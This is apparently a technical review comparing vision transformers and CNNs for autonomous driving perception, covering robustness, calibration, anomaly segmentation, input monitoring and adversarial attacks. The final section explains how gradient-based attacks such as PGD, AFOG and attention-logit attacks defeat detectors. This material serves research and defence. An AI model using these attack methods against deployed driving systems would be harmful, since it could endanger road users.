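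*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tests global context more directly, because it requires a model to recognise objects from scattered fragments of their outlines. The study compared only models trained on ImageNet. The CNNs averaged 32.5% and the ViTs 31.2%, which is not a significant difference. ViTs can connect distant fragments in one layer, but this gave them no measurable benefit in a task that seems to need it.

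ViTs do outperform CNNs when pretrained on more data. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared versions of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on the same collection of captioned images, though they differed in size and computation. The ViTs were substantially more accurate and more robust than the ResNets in tests that included driving. Size alone may not explain much of this difference. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) found no correlation between a model's number of weights and its use of robust features. Three transformers outperformed the CNNs in that test, although the study notes that EfficientNet, a CNN, can be about as robust on standard benchmarks.

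### What pretraining without labels adds

Self-supervised models, such as the DINO series, learn from images without human labels. Hesse and colleagues compared models that started from self-supervised weights with ordinary versions of the same designs. After fine-tuning, which updates all the weights using labelled images, the self-supervised group kept 73% of its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, while the ordinary group kept 58%. That 15-point difference is nearly twice the difference between transformers and CNNs in the size-matched comparison.

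Freezing the pretrained weights and training only a final linear layer gave no such gain. This group, which included DINOv2, kept 59% on unfamiliar kinds of picture, against 58% for ordinary models, and 61% under corruption, against 66%. Driving systems that reuse frozen features usually train a larger network on top, so they may benefit more from them.

Self-supervised models have usually been trained on more images too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data. Data can't explain all of the benefit, because Hiera-B, a self-supervised transformer trained only on ImageNet, still kept 76% of its accuracy both under corruption and on unfamiliar kinds of picture. The benefit doesn't require attention either. ConvNeXtV2-B, a self-supervised CNN, kept 79% under corruption and 82% on unfamiliar kinds of picture, compared with 81% and 86% for EVA02-B,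 the transformer with the best overall rating in the study.

Changing the training recipe can also make models less robust. One modern 600-epoch recipe raised average clean accuracy from 79% to 80%, but lowered the share of that accuracy kept on unfamiliar kinds of images from 52% to 31%. This drop is larger than any difference between CNNs and transformers in the study, so a comparison that trains the two families with different recipes is weak evidence about the effect of attention.

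### When every patch describes the whole scene

Global attention could make a driving model less robust. After several layers, the token for a patch of road also carries information about the trees, the sky and the parked cars. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this repeats the same information across all the patches. A driving policy trained on such features could learn accidental associations, such as between a type of tree and a bend in the road, and fail where the trees are different.

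The repetition was measured in features from BLIP-2, a vision-language model, for 10,000 driving frames. Each image patch had a feature vector of 64 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of these numbers that vary most, and just 17 of the 64 possible components accounted for 90% of the variance. The features of patches far apart in the image were also often strongly correlated.

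Their remedy, Stochastic Patch Selection, works as follows:

1. For each frame, it picks half of the patches at random.
2. It computes features only for those patches and puts zeros in place of the others.
3. The policy receives the grid with every remaining patch in its original position, and outputs steering and throttle.

Because the selection changes with every frame, the policy cannot depend on any particular patch. Mallak and colleagues trained it on rural roads on dry summer days and tested it in 14 other conditions in the VISTA simulator. Each episode lasted about 20 seconds, and they scored the share the car completed before it left its lane, came dangerously close to an object or turned too far off course. Random selection raised the average score from 84.2% to 90.4%, with gains of about 10 points in the city and 3 on rural roads. Keeping only 30% of the patches still gave 88.7%.

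Mallak and colleagues also report that the method makes processing 2.4 times faster, but they got this figure by adding the percentage gains of separate processing steps. The times they list total 2.19 seconds per frame without the method and 1.13 seconds with it, a speedup of about 1.9 times. At either speed, BLIP-2 remains too slow for a car in traffic.

The experiment shows that random selection helps, but not that attention caused the problem. Mallak and colleagues use algebra to argue that it did: each output of an attention layer is a weighted average over all the patches, so information must mix. The algebra doesn't show how much of the measured repetition comes from mixing. Road and sky fill much of a typical frame, and almost any network would produce similar features for their patches. CNN features overlap too, because neighbouring receptive fields cover many of the same pixels.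 Mallak and colleagues did not measure repetition in CNN features or apply random selection to them, and either test would have helped to settle whether attention was the cause.

Another, simpler explanation for the gain is that hiding random parts of the input during training prevents overfitting, a long-established technique that also works in networks without attention. The study does not identify a particular false cue that the policy stopped using. With DINO features, random selection also raised the average over seven conditions from 82.7% to 86.0%, but those features come from a transformer too.

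Pretraining made a much larger difference than random selection. A convolutional policy without a foundation model averaged 55%, compared with 84% for BLIP-2 features before any selection. Mallak and colleagues also report that transformer policies without a foundation model performed about as well as the convolutional one. But in Mallak and Maalouf's study of separate driving factors, which used the same simulator, a small ViT beat a CNN by 17 points. The advantage of attention without pretraining therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

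### Objects in the wrong surroundings

Context helps when objects appear where they usually do. When they don't, as with a mattress on a motorway or a pedestrian in a tunnel, a model that uses the whole image could in principle be misled more easily by the surroundings.

Pinto and colleagues tested this on photographs by cutting out objects and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from another picture of the same class, and others came from a random different class. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of background measures how much a model relies on the background.

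| Model | Matching background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 83.2 | 76.2 | 7.0 |
| Swin-B | 90.9 | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| ViT-B | 92.4 | 88.0 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 94.0 | 90.4 | 3.5 |

The transformers relied on the background less than the old CNN did and slightly more than the modern one. The size-matched comparison by Hesse and colleagues found the reverse order, with a difference of only one percentage point. Neither result suggests that global attention makes a classifier especially easy to mislead. But the object is large and central in most of these photographs. A distant pedestrian provides far less visual evidence, so a detector may have to rely more on the surroundings.

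The driving simulations are closer to real driving but test something slightly different. When Mallak and colleagues replaced the other cars with animals, the BLIP-2 policy's score changed by at most four points in any condition. However, the policy only had to steer around the animal, not recognise it.

How a model was trained affected its reliance on the background more than whether it was a CNN or a transformer. In a similar background-swapping test by Hesse and colleagues, fine-tuned self-supervised models scored 95% and ordinary ones 93%. When the features were frozen and only a linear layer was trained, the self-supervised models scored 88%. The lower score is surprising because self-supervised transformers are known for attention maps that closely follow the outlines of objects. So an attention map that highlights a pedestrian is poor evidence that the model's decision depends on the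 pedestrian.

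## Do these models know when a scene is unlike their training data?

Even the models that perform best in snow and darkness still mislabel large parts of a street. The danger of those mistakes depends partly on the model's confidence in them. If a network labels a fallen crate as road with 55% confidence, the planner can slow down until the view is clearer, but at 99% confidence nothing would prompt it to slow down. A model that makes fewer errors, all with high confidence, can therefore be more dangerous than a less accurate one whose confidence falls when it is wrong.

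The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts all predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of predictions in bin i and N is the total. Suppose the top bin has an average confidence of 95%, but only 70% of its predictions are right. The gap is 25 points. If the bin holds 60% of all pixels, it adds 15 points to the ECE.

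A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores don't help identify its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of zero.

### More accurate, but no better calibrated

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of this question for road scenes. The researchers tested segmentation models, all trained on Cityscapes, on Indian streets (IDD) and in fog, rain, snow and darkness (ACDC). The transformers were SETR, SegFormer and Segmenter, which adds a transformer decoder to a ViT. The CNNs were ConvNeXt and several older ResNets.

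From Cityscapes to ACDC, segmentation error (100 minus mIoU) roughly doubled for the recent models and tripled for the ResNets, while calibration error (ECE) grew about fortyfold for all of them. The table gives absolute figures for four of the models, with ECE in percentage points.

| Model | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, IDD | ECE, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 46.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 19.6 |
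| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 60.6 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 59.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 63.2 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 18.6 |

The fortyfold figure overstates the decline because it is relative to the lowest calibration error that any model had on Cityscapes. Compared with their own Cityscapes errors, these four models got 11 to 30 times worse. Their calibration on ACDC is still poor, with confidence and accuracy differing by about 20 points on average. Neither attention nor a modern CNN design improved calibration much. The best and worst of the four models are 16.5 points apart in mIoU on ACDC but less than 3 points apart in ECE.

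De Jorge and colleagues also tested how well a model's confidence separates the pixels it labels correctly from those it gets wrong. The ResNets did best on Cityscapes, and the recent models did best on ACDC.

One test of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection averaged the confidence over all pixels of an image and checked whether Cityscapes images scored higher than images from IDD and ACDC. A small ResNet-18 did best, and models with a higher mIoU tended to do worse. This makes some sense, because a model that still recognises most of a rainy street has some reason to stay confident, while a weak model loses confidence as soon as anything changes. But the strong models were also far too confident on ACDC, so their confidence was only partly justified.

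### Correcting the confidence afterwards

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits for a pixel by one number T before the softmax. Suppose the logits for road, pavement and car are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax gives road 94%. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and road gets 74%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label does not change. Developers choose T using labelled images held out from training.

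A temperature T fitted on Cityscapes images suits Cityscapes. De Jorge and colleagues found that scaling with this T improved calibration for all networks, but left the calibration error on IDD and ACDC far above that on Cityscapes. They then tried two methods that adapt T to the content of each image.

- The first sorts the calibration images into 16 clusters and gives each cluster its own temperature. With only Cityscapes images to cluster, this helped little, because a night scene has no similar cluster to join. It worked well once the calibration images included IDD and ACDC.
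- The second, local temperature scaling, trains a small network to predict a temperature for every pixel from the image and the logits. Even when it had seen only Cityscapes, it clearly reduced the error on ACDC. For some models it beat a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself. It also made wrong pixels easier to pick out there.

On Cityscapes, however, plain temperature scaling remained the best choice. Clustering can raise the overall ECE while lowering it within each cluster. If a model is 10 points overconfident on half the pixels in a bin and 10 points underconfident on the other half, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. If clustering leaves both halves 5 points overconfident, the ECE rises to 5.

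Local temperature scaling also had a flaw, because adding the same constant to all of a pixel's logits can change the temperature that the small network predicts, even though it leaves the pixel's probabilities unchanged. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, remove this dependence by giving the network log-probabilities instead of logits. Corrections of this kind generally improved calibration across several methods, including on corrupted images. They also warn that more flexible methods, which rescale each class separately, can change the labels and make the segmentation worse.

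### Later results on calibration

A year after the study by de Jorge and colleagues, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reported much lower calibration errors. The test images included ACDC and Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops, lens flare and inserted objects. SegFormer-B5 had an average ECE of 30.7, while a DINOv2 backbone with a single linear layer, fine-tuned on Cityscapes, had 1.7.

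A small ViT pretrained only on ImageNet also had an ECE of 1.7, with an mIoU of just 44.9, so DINOv2's pretraining may not be the reason for the low ECE. The team that trained both models used no calibration method and could not explain the low values. Many errors still went undetected despite the low ECE. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the correct pixels, the DINOv2 model also accepted 38% of the wrong ones, and SegFormer accepted 72%.

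The part of the network after the backbone also mattered. With the largest DINOv2 backbone, replacing the linear layer with a Mask2Former decoder raised the ECE from 1.8 to 5.0 but made the model much better at detecting unknown objects. Across all submissions, scores for known classes were uncorrelated with scores for unknown objects.

This may help explain why a later study found no such advantage for DINOv2. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, put ResNet-50, Swin and DINOv2 backbones under the same Mask2Former head and trained them on either Cityscapes or simulated street scenes. No backbone was clearly best at calibration or at detecting failures, and all of them got much worse when tested on the other dataset. But they had trouble training DINOv2, so their result is weak evidence against it. They also averaged several predictions per image, for example with the image flipped. This often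 improved calibration, but results got worse for some combinations of dataset and task, and every extra prediction takes time.

Results from image classification are more encouraging but may not carry over to road scenes. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that recent classifiers, including the CNN ConvNeXt and the transformers EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Corruption lowered their accuracy more than their confidence, so their calibration improved. On the road scenes above, however, ConvNeXt became badly miscalibrated. Temperature scaling fitted in good conditions can also worsen calibration in bad ones. In the same study, it raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two strongest levels of corruption.

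### Objects that no class claims

Calibration concerns the classes a model was trained on, but a road scene can contain objects outside those classes, such as a sofa on the motorway. At every pixel, the softmax of an ordinary segmentation network still assigns the training classes probabilities that sum to 100%. The classic way to detect unknown objects is to flag pixels with low confidence. But confidence is also low along kerbs, where the network doesn't clearly separate road from pavement, so this method produces many false alarms.

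Transformers that segment by masks offer a better starting point. In Mask2Former, each query n outputs class probabilities Pₙ and a mask Mₙ, which gives every pixel a separate score from 0 to 1 for belonging to that query's region. The score for class k at a pixel x is

S_k(x) = Σₙ Pₙ(k) × Mₙ(x).

The mask values at a pixel do not have to sum to a fixed total, so all of them can be near zero. Where this happens, the model has not matched the region to any class.

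There are two main ways to turn this into an anomaly score. Mask2Anomaly, which Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) present in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, uses 1 − max S_k. RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the evidence for every class instead. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, define its score as −Σ tanh(S_k), where tanh is a function that flattens out for large values. In both, a higher score means a more suspicious pixel. Some invented values show the difference:

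| Pixel | Class scores | 1 − max S_k | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | road 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.74 |
| Kerb | road 0.5, pavement 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.92 |
| Sofa | road 0.05, car 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.10 |

The first score places the kerb halfway between the road and the sofa, but RbA adds the two half-votes together, so the kerb's anomaly score is no higher than the road's.

This works only if the queries behave like independent detectors, one per class. To check, Nayal and colleagues switched off all queries except the one specialised in a given class. IoU stayed the same for most classes but fell for rare ones such as trains, trucks and buses.

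Rai and colleagues found that low scores alone did not work well in Mask2Former, so they made three changes. In the original decoder, each query attends only to the region it has already marked as its object, so it can miss an unknown object in the background. They added a second attention step that covers the rest of the image. They also trained the model on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and deleted alarms in regions labelled as background, such as sky or buildings, but not in those labelled as road. The resulting model, Mask2Anomaly, cut the false-positive rate by an average of 60% compared with the best earlier method. However, the deletion step could remove a correct alarm if the model mistakes a fallen load for a wall.

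Pasting foreign objects into training images, known as outlier exposure, can greatly reduce false positives. In their review *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) list a false-positive rate for RbA of 3.33% without it and 0.08% with it. They worry that models may learn to recognise the pasted objects, usually taken from COCO, and miss things that look different.

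### How many false alarms?

Most studies report FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels a model flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the pixels on unknown objects. The most common benchmark is SegmentMeIfYouCan, whose test labels are secret. Its anomaly track has 100 test images with mostly large objects, and its obstacle track has 327 with small objects on the road.

The table shows results that Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) collected in *LARAD*, along with results for their own model, also called LARAD. PEBAL and PixOOD score pixels individually, while the others use masks. AP is average precision for pixels on unknown objects.

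| Method | FPR95, anomalies | AP, anomalies | FPR95, obstacles | AP, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 40.8% | 49.1 | 12.7% | 5.0 |
| PixOOD | 54.3% | 68.9 | 0.30% | 88.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 14.6% | 88.7 | 0.20% | 93.3 |
| RbA | 11.6% | 90.9 | 0.50% | 91.8 |
| UNO | 2.0% | 96.3 | 0.20% | 93.2 |
| LARAD | 2.5% | 96.6 | 0.07% | 90.6 |

Masks clearly help with large objects. This does not require a transformer backbone, since Mask2Anomaly uses a ResNet-50 and only its decoder is a transformer. The figures are also uncertain, since Mu and colleagues list 0.50% for RbA on obstacles, about six times the 0.08% in the review.

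The order changes on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which shows small items on German streets. LARAD has an FPR95 of 11.6% there, and PixOOD only 0.5%. Mu and colleagues attribute this to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated objects. They designed it to rely on layout because a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside and dangerous in the lane, but a model that looks for unfamiliar textures treats both the same. They therefore trained LARAD on Cityscapes images in which ordinary roadside objects had been moved onto the road. Attention to the whole scene helps LARAD detect misplaced objects only because it was trained on images where layout matters, and it seems to make small objects harder to detect.

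FPR95 can be misleading. On a related version of Lost and Found, Shoeb and colleagues list 100% for a method called LR, meaning it had to flag every ordinary pixel to reach 95% of the unknown ones. Yet LR was the best method there at finding whole objects, with an average F1 score of 73. If a method completely misses slightly more than 5% of the unknown pixels, the threshold has to fall until nearly every pixel is flagged. Conversely, RbA flagged only 0.08% of ordinary pixels on the obstacle track, but its F1 score for whole objects was 57, well below UNO's 78. A planner reacts to objects, so the F1 score for whole objects is more useful for planning.

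Some systems add another model to filter out false alarms. *OoDDINO* (2025) combines RbA with an object detector, which cuts FPR95 from 11.6% to 7.7% on anomalies and from 0.5% to 0.05% on obstacles. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a frozen Mask2Former to find the road surface, looks for gaps in it, and uses CLIP to dismiss gaps that show something ordinary. This method needs no retraining, but Mu and colleagues argue that chains of large models are too slow for a car.

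Nearly all of these tests are done in good weather. In *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 468 images with 48 kinds of unknown object, including 218 images in conditions such as rain, fog, snow and darkness. Mask2Anomaly and other leading methods did much worse on this collection, partly because bad weather makes ordinary surfaces look strange and causes false alarms. *ClimaOoD* (2025) describes even this collection as too small for a robust evaluation.

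### Monitoring the whole image

A separate monitor can judge whether the image as a whole resembles the training data, without access to the perception network. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built such monitors from foundation models. Each works in three steps:

1. A frozen foundation model turns every Cityscapes training image into one feature vector.
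2. A statistical model learns which regions of the feature space these vectors occupy.
3. For a new image, the monitor computes how likely its vector is under that model and raises an alarm if the likelihood is too low.

The study also uses the term FPR95 but defines it differently. The threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass (missed alarms).

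The best monitor used the Swin backbone of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. It missed between 2% and 8% of the ACDC images in fog, in snow and at night, but 35% of those in rain. It missed none of the Indian images and 16% of the Lost and Found images. The same kind of backbone trained only on ImageNet missed 44% of the Lost and Found images. Monitors based on the confidence of a ResNet-50 segmentation network did worse still, and one that used the spread of the network's class probabilities missed 88%.

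Broad pretraining explains more of a model's ability to detect unfamiliar scenes than attention does. With the same statistical method, a large CLIP ResNet missed 23% of the Lost and Found images and a CLIP ViT missed 33%.

It is less certain that the monitors detect the objects themselves. In Lost and Found, unknown objects cover only about 0.12% of the pixels, so a monitor that represents each image as a single vector may be responding to the kind of street instead. Keser and colleagues also tested the monitors on Cityscapes images with computer-generated objects added, which keeps the street the same. The best monitor missed only 2% of these, but it may have detected traces of the editing.

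To see whether the alarms predict errors, they ranked the Indian images by likelihood and ran a segmentation network on them. The network scored 43.6 mIoU on all the images and 49.4 on the quarter with the highest likelihood, so the ranking somewhat predicts errors. But rejecting three quarters of the images to gain about 6 points would be impractical for a car that has to keep driving.

Quantization, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits, may weaken such models when they run on a car's computer. Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, tested it on four small ViTs with general photographs. At 8 bits, accuracy hardly changed. At 4 bits, the model that had been the most accurate fell from 82.7% to 65.3%. The ability to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones, measured by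 average precision, fell by 15 and 19 points in two models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k, and by 9.5 and 12 points in their counterparts trained on ImageNet-1k alone. More pretraining data made this ability more fragile, at least in these models, so a developer should test a monitor at the bit width it will use in the car.

### What a car can do with an alarm

An alarm about an object gives the planner the object's location, so the car can treat that region as an obstacle and brake or steer around it, even without knowing what it is. An alarm about the whole image gives no location, so the car can only become more cautious, by slowing down, relying more on radar or lidar if it has them, asking the driver to take over, or stopping somewhere safe. The NHTSA investigation into Tesla concerns this kind of warning. Developers can also save and label the flagged images for the next round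 of training.

False alarms limit how strongly a car can react. The threshold used by Keser and colleagues flags 5% of familiar images. At twelve frames per second, that is 36 false alarms a minute from a single camera. If one frame in 10,000 showed something unfamiliar, even a monitor that caught 95% of those frames would raise more than 500 false alarms for every correct one. Braking hard each time would risk rear-end collisions, and a driver who received that many warnings would soon ignore them.

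The car could respond only if an alarm persists, for example for five more frames (0.42 seconds). This filters out brief false alarms, but not those caused by a shadow or a wet patch that looks strange in every frame. Many more false alarms are acceptable for a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator, than for an emergency stop, so the car could ease off at a low alarm threshold and make an emergency stop only at a much higher one.

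## How do adversarial inputs defeat attention-based models?

An attacker searches for a change to the image, within a set limit, that does great harm, whereas fog and darkness occur by chance. The search works much like training, which adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

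### Projected gradient descent

Most pixel attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form that Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, give, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))),

where xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, J the loss and α the size of a step. The gradient ∇J shows, for every pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the sign, and moves each value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value has left the budget, Clip moves it back to the edge. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value can get from its original level to the edge in four steps. The usual ten steps leave room to change course, because the gradient is different for each new image.

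Small changes to an image can do a lot of harm because their effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and one attack step changes each by α in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by α times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because about half of its changes lower the loss.

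A model may withstand an attack only because the attack's search for adversarial inputs was weak. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. AutoAttack is much harder to withstand because it runs four different attacks, two of them refined versions of projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Are ViTs harder to attack than CNNs?

Early studies suggested that vision transformers (ViTs) resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reported an advantage for ViTs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and Shao and colleagues found a large one. The table shows the percentage of images that some of their models classified correctly under AutoAttack. The attack budgets are in grey levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

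| Model | No attack | 0.26 levels | 0.77 levels | 1.3 levels | 2.6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L | 79.2 | 46.6 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S (CNN) | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ViTs have a clear lead at the smallest budget, a quarter of a grey level, but an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a change that small. At 1.3 grey levels, both ViTs score 1% or less. Swin does worse than ConvNeXt at the smallest budget, so attention alone doesn't explain the ViTs' lead. Swin's score also depends heavily on the attack, and was 40.0 under PGD at the same budget.

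In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested attacks that changed each pixel by at most one grey level. Among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ResNets did better against FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, while ViTs did better against PGD, which takes several. They suspect that the difference comes from the ViT's first layer, which turns each patch into a token in one operation. This may help a single gradient step coordinate its changes over a larger area, an advantage that disappears when the attack takes several steps.

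Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, disputed the early claim. PGD perturbations of up to about 16 grey levels reduced all seven of their ImageNet models, three ViTs and four CNNs, to 0% accuracy. They call ViTs "just as vulnerable" as the other models. Results differed between models under the one-step FGSM, where the largest CNN kept 61% accuracy and no ViT kept more than 30%.

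These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mahmood and colleagues allowed changes about 60 times as large as the smallest in the table. ViTs have an advantage when changes are a fraction of a grey level, but they lose it well before changes reach the eight grey levels that many attacks on detectors use. Some of the advantage may also come from training, because Shao and colleagues compared public models that different teams had trained in different ways, a kind of comparison that Bai, Mei and colleagues criticised.

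Pretraining on more images helped a lot in bad weather but is less dependable against adversarial inputs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that it made models more robust to changes of one grey level. In tests by Shao and colleagues, however, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images scored 8.1% at the smallest budget, while the ResNet-50 in the table, trained only on ImageNet, scored 13.2%.

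To explain the ViTs' lead, Shao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations and then removed either their high or their low frequencies. At a budget of 2.6 grey levels, the high-frequency part alone left ViT-B with 33.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 3.3%, while the low-frequency part left them with 55.8% and 59.0%. This fits Park and Kim's finding that attention smooths away rapid changes. But the perturbations were filtered only after they had been computed, and an attacker who searched only for low-frequency changes might do more damage to a ViT. Placing a CNN in front of the ViT, an arrangement DETR also uses, reduced its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7% at the smallest budget.

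### Perturbations that cross between families

Mahmood and colleagues measured how often a perturbation computed on one model transfers, meaning that it also causes another model to misclassify the image. For each pair of models, they used 1,000 images that both had classified correctly. BiT, in the table below, is a ResNet pretrained on a larger image collection.

| Perturbation computed on | Fools ViT-L | Fools BiT-50 | Fools ResNet-50 |
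|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% |
| BiT-50 | 8.4% | – | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 55.3% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% |

Perturbations transfer well from one ViT to another and poorly from CNNs to ViTs, but those made for ViTs fool CNNs fairly often. Shao and colleagues also saw this asymmetry, and suggest that a perturbation made for a ViT relies less on fine patterns specific to one model. However, perturbations made for ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 more often than those made for BiT-50 did, even though BiT-50 is also a CNN, so differences in training can hinder transfer as much as differences in architecture.

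The size of the change matters too. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that perturbations from the other model family, when limited to one grey level, lowered a model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* presents a newer attack that used the transformer CaiT as its source and succeeded against ViT-B in 79.4% of cases and against ResNet-50 in 49.7%. The attack also steers the model's attention map towards a false justification for the wrong answer, so an engineer who checked the map might not notice the attack.

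Adversarial images that fool one kind of model often fail to fool the other, so one possible defence is to use both and choose between them at random for each image. Mahmood and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on ImageNet by 32 points against an attacker who could only submit images and observe the answers. It did little against an attacker with both sets of weights, who could fool the pair in 91.8% of attempts by combining the two models' gradients.

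### Attacks on detection transformers

An attack on a detector has to spoil every box in the image, sometimes dozens. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* that ordinary PGD can do this to DETR, even with a loss that covers only object classes. With ten steps and changes of at most ten grey levels, the attack reduced the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) from 42.0 to 9.5 on COCO and from 37.8 to 4.4 on KITTI street scenes.

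They also designed an attack for DETR that increases classification and box errors at every decoder layer, not just the last. On COCO, it did about as much damage as PGD, and its changes to the image were less visible. DETR-R50 fell to 8.4 mAP under this attack, compared with 9.5 under PGD and 7.0 under PGD with larger steps. On KITTI, the attack was weaker than PGD and left the model with 7.5 mAP.

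Nazeri and colleagues describe transfer from DETR to the CNN detector Faster R-CNN as limited, but it was considerable on KITTI's street scenes. They measure transfer as the target model's mAP loss divided by the source model's, which was between 51 and 71% on COCO and between 72 and 106% on KITTI. The KITTI figures partly reflect Faster R-CNN's high starting mAP. In the test with PGD and DETR-R50, for example, DETR lost 33.4 points and the ratio was 77.6%, so Faster R-CNN lost about 26 of its 55.3 points. Faster R-CNN's loss was 47% of its accuracy, compared with 88% for DETR, but that is still enough to make it unsafe in traffic.

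Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, made the search for adversarial perturbations more efficient. Their attack, AFOG, learns both a perturbation and a map that sets how strongly each pixel's change counts. They call this map attention, but it is separate from the detector's own attention. The map made the attack about 15% more effective on average.

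The AFOG attack, limited to ten steps and a perturbation of 8/255, reduced DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP on COCO. DETA, the detector from *NMS Strikes Back*, was the most resistant of the twelve tested, falling from 62.9 to 25.6 mAP. But when Yahn and colleagues changed the attack's goal to making every object disappear, DETA fell to 3.7 mAP, which showed that its apparent robustness was due to a weakness in the first attack.

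On a data-centre processor, the attack took about 1.5 seconds per image for DETR-R50 and 54 seconds for EVA, which has a billion weights. Camera frames are 83 milliseconds apart, so an attacker could not compute a new perturbation of this kind for each frame.

### Attacking the attention weights directly

Yahn and colleagues also examined how attention inside DETR changed during an attack. In an unaltered picture of an elephant, a token on the animal attended to the rest of its body. By the eighth step of the attack, it no longer did. In examples where the attack failed, tokens on an object still attended to other parts of it.

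Jayasundara and colleagues made these links the target. Their loss contains nothing about boxes or classes, and the attack works in three steps:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and select the tokens that lie inside its predicted boxes.
2. Take those tokens' attention logits in the last encoder layer and compute a corrupted version of them.
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation that brings the real logits as close as possible to the corrupted ones.

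Four kinds of corruption were tested, and the earlier example of a half-hidden pedestrian shows how they differ. In that example, the patch with the head and shoulders had logits of 2 for the feet, 1 for itself and 0 for the wall, and the evidence for a person was 0.70. The table shows what the evidence would be if the logits matched each target exactly and nothing else changed. It then gives the measured mAP of two detectors with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps.

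| Target | Logits: feet, itself, wall | Evidence in the example | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise, no target | – | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion: all logits equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: order reversed | 0, 1, 2 | 0.18 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Permutation: logits shuffled | 1, 0, 2 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Peak-suppression: the least relevant patch gets the peak, the rest the minimum | 0, 0, 2 | 0.14 | 2.48 | 1.59 |

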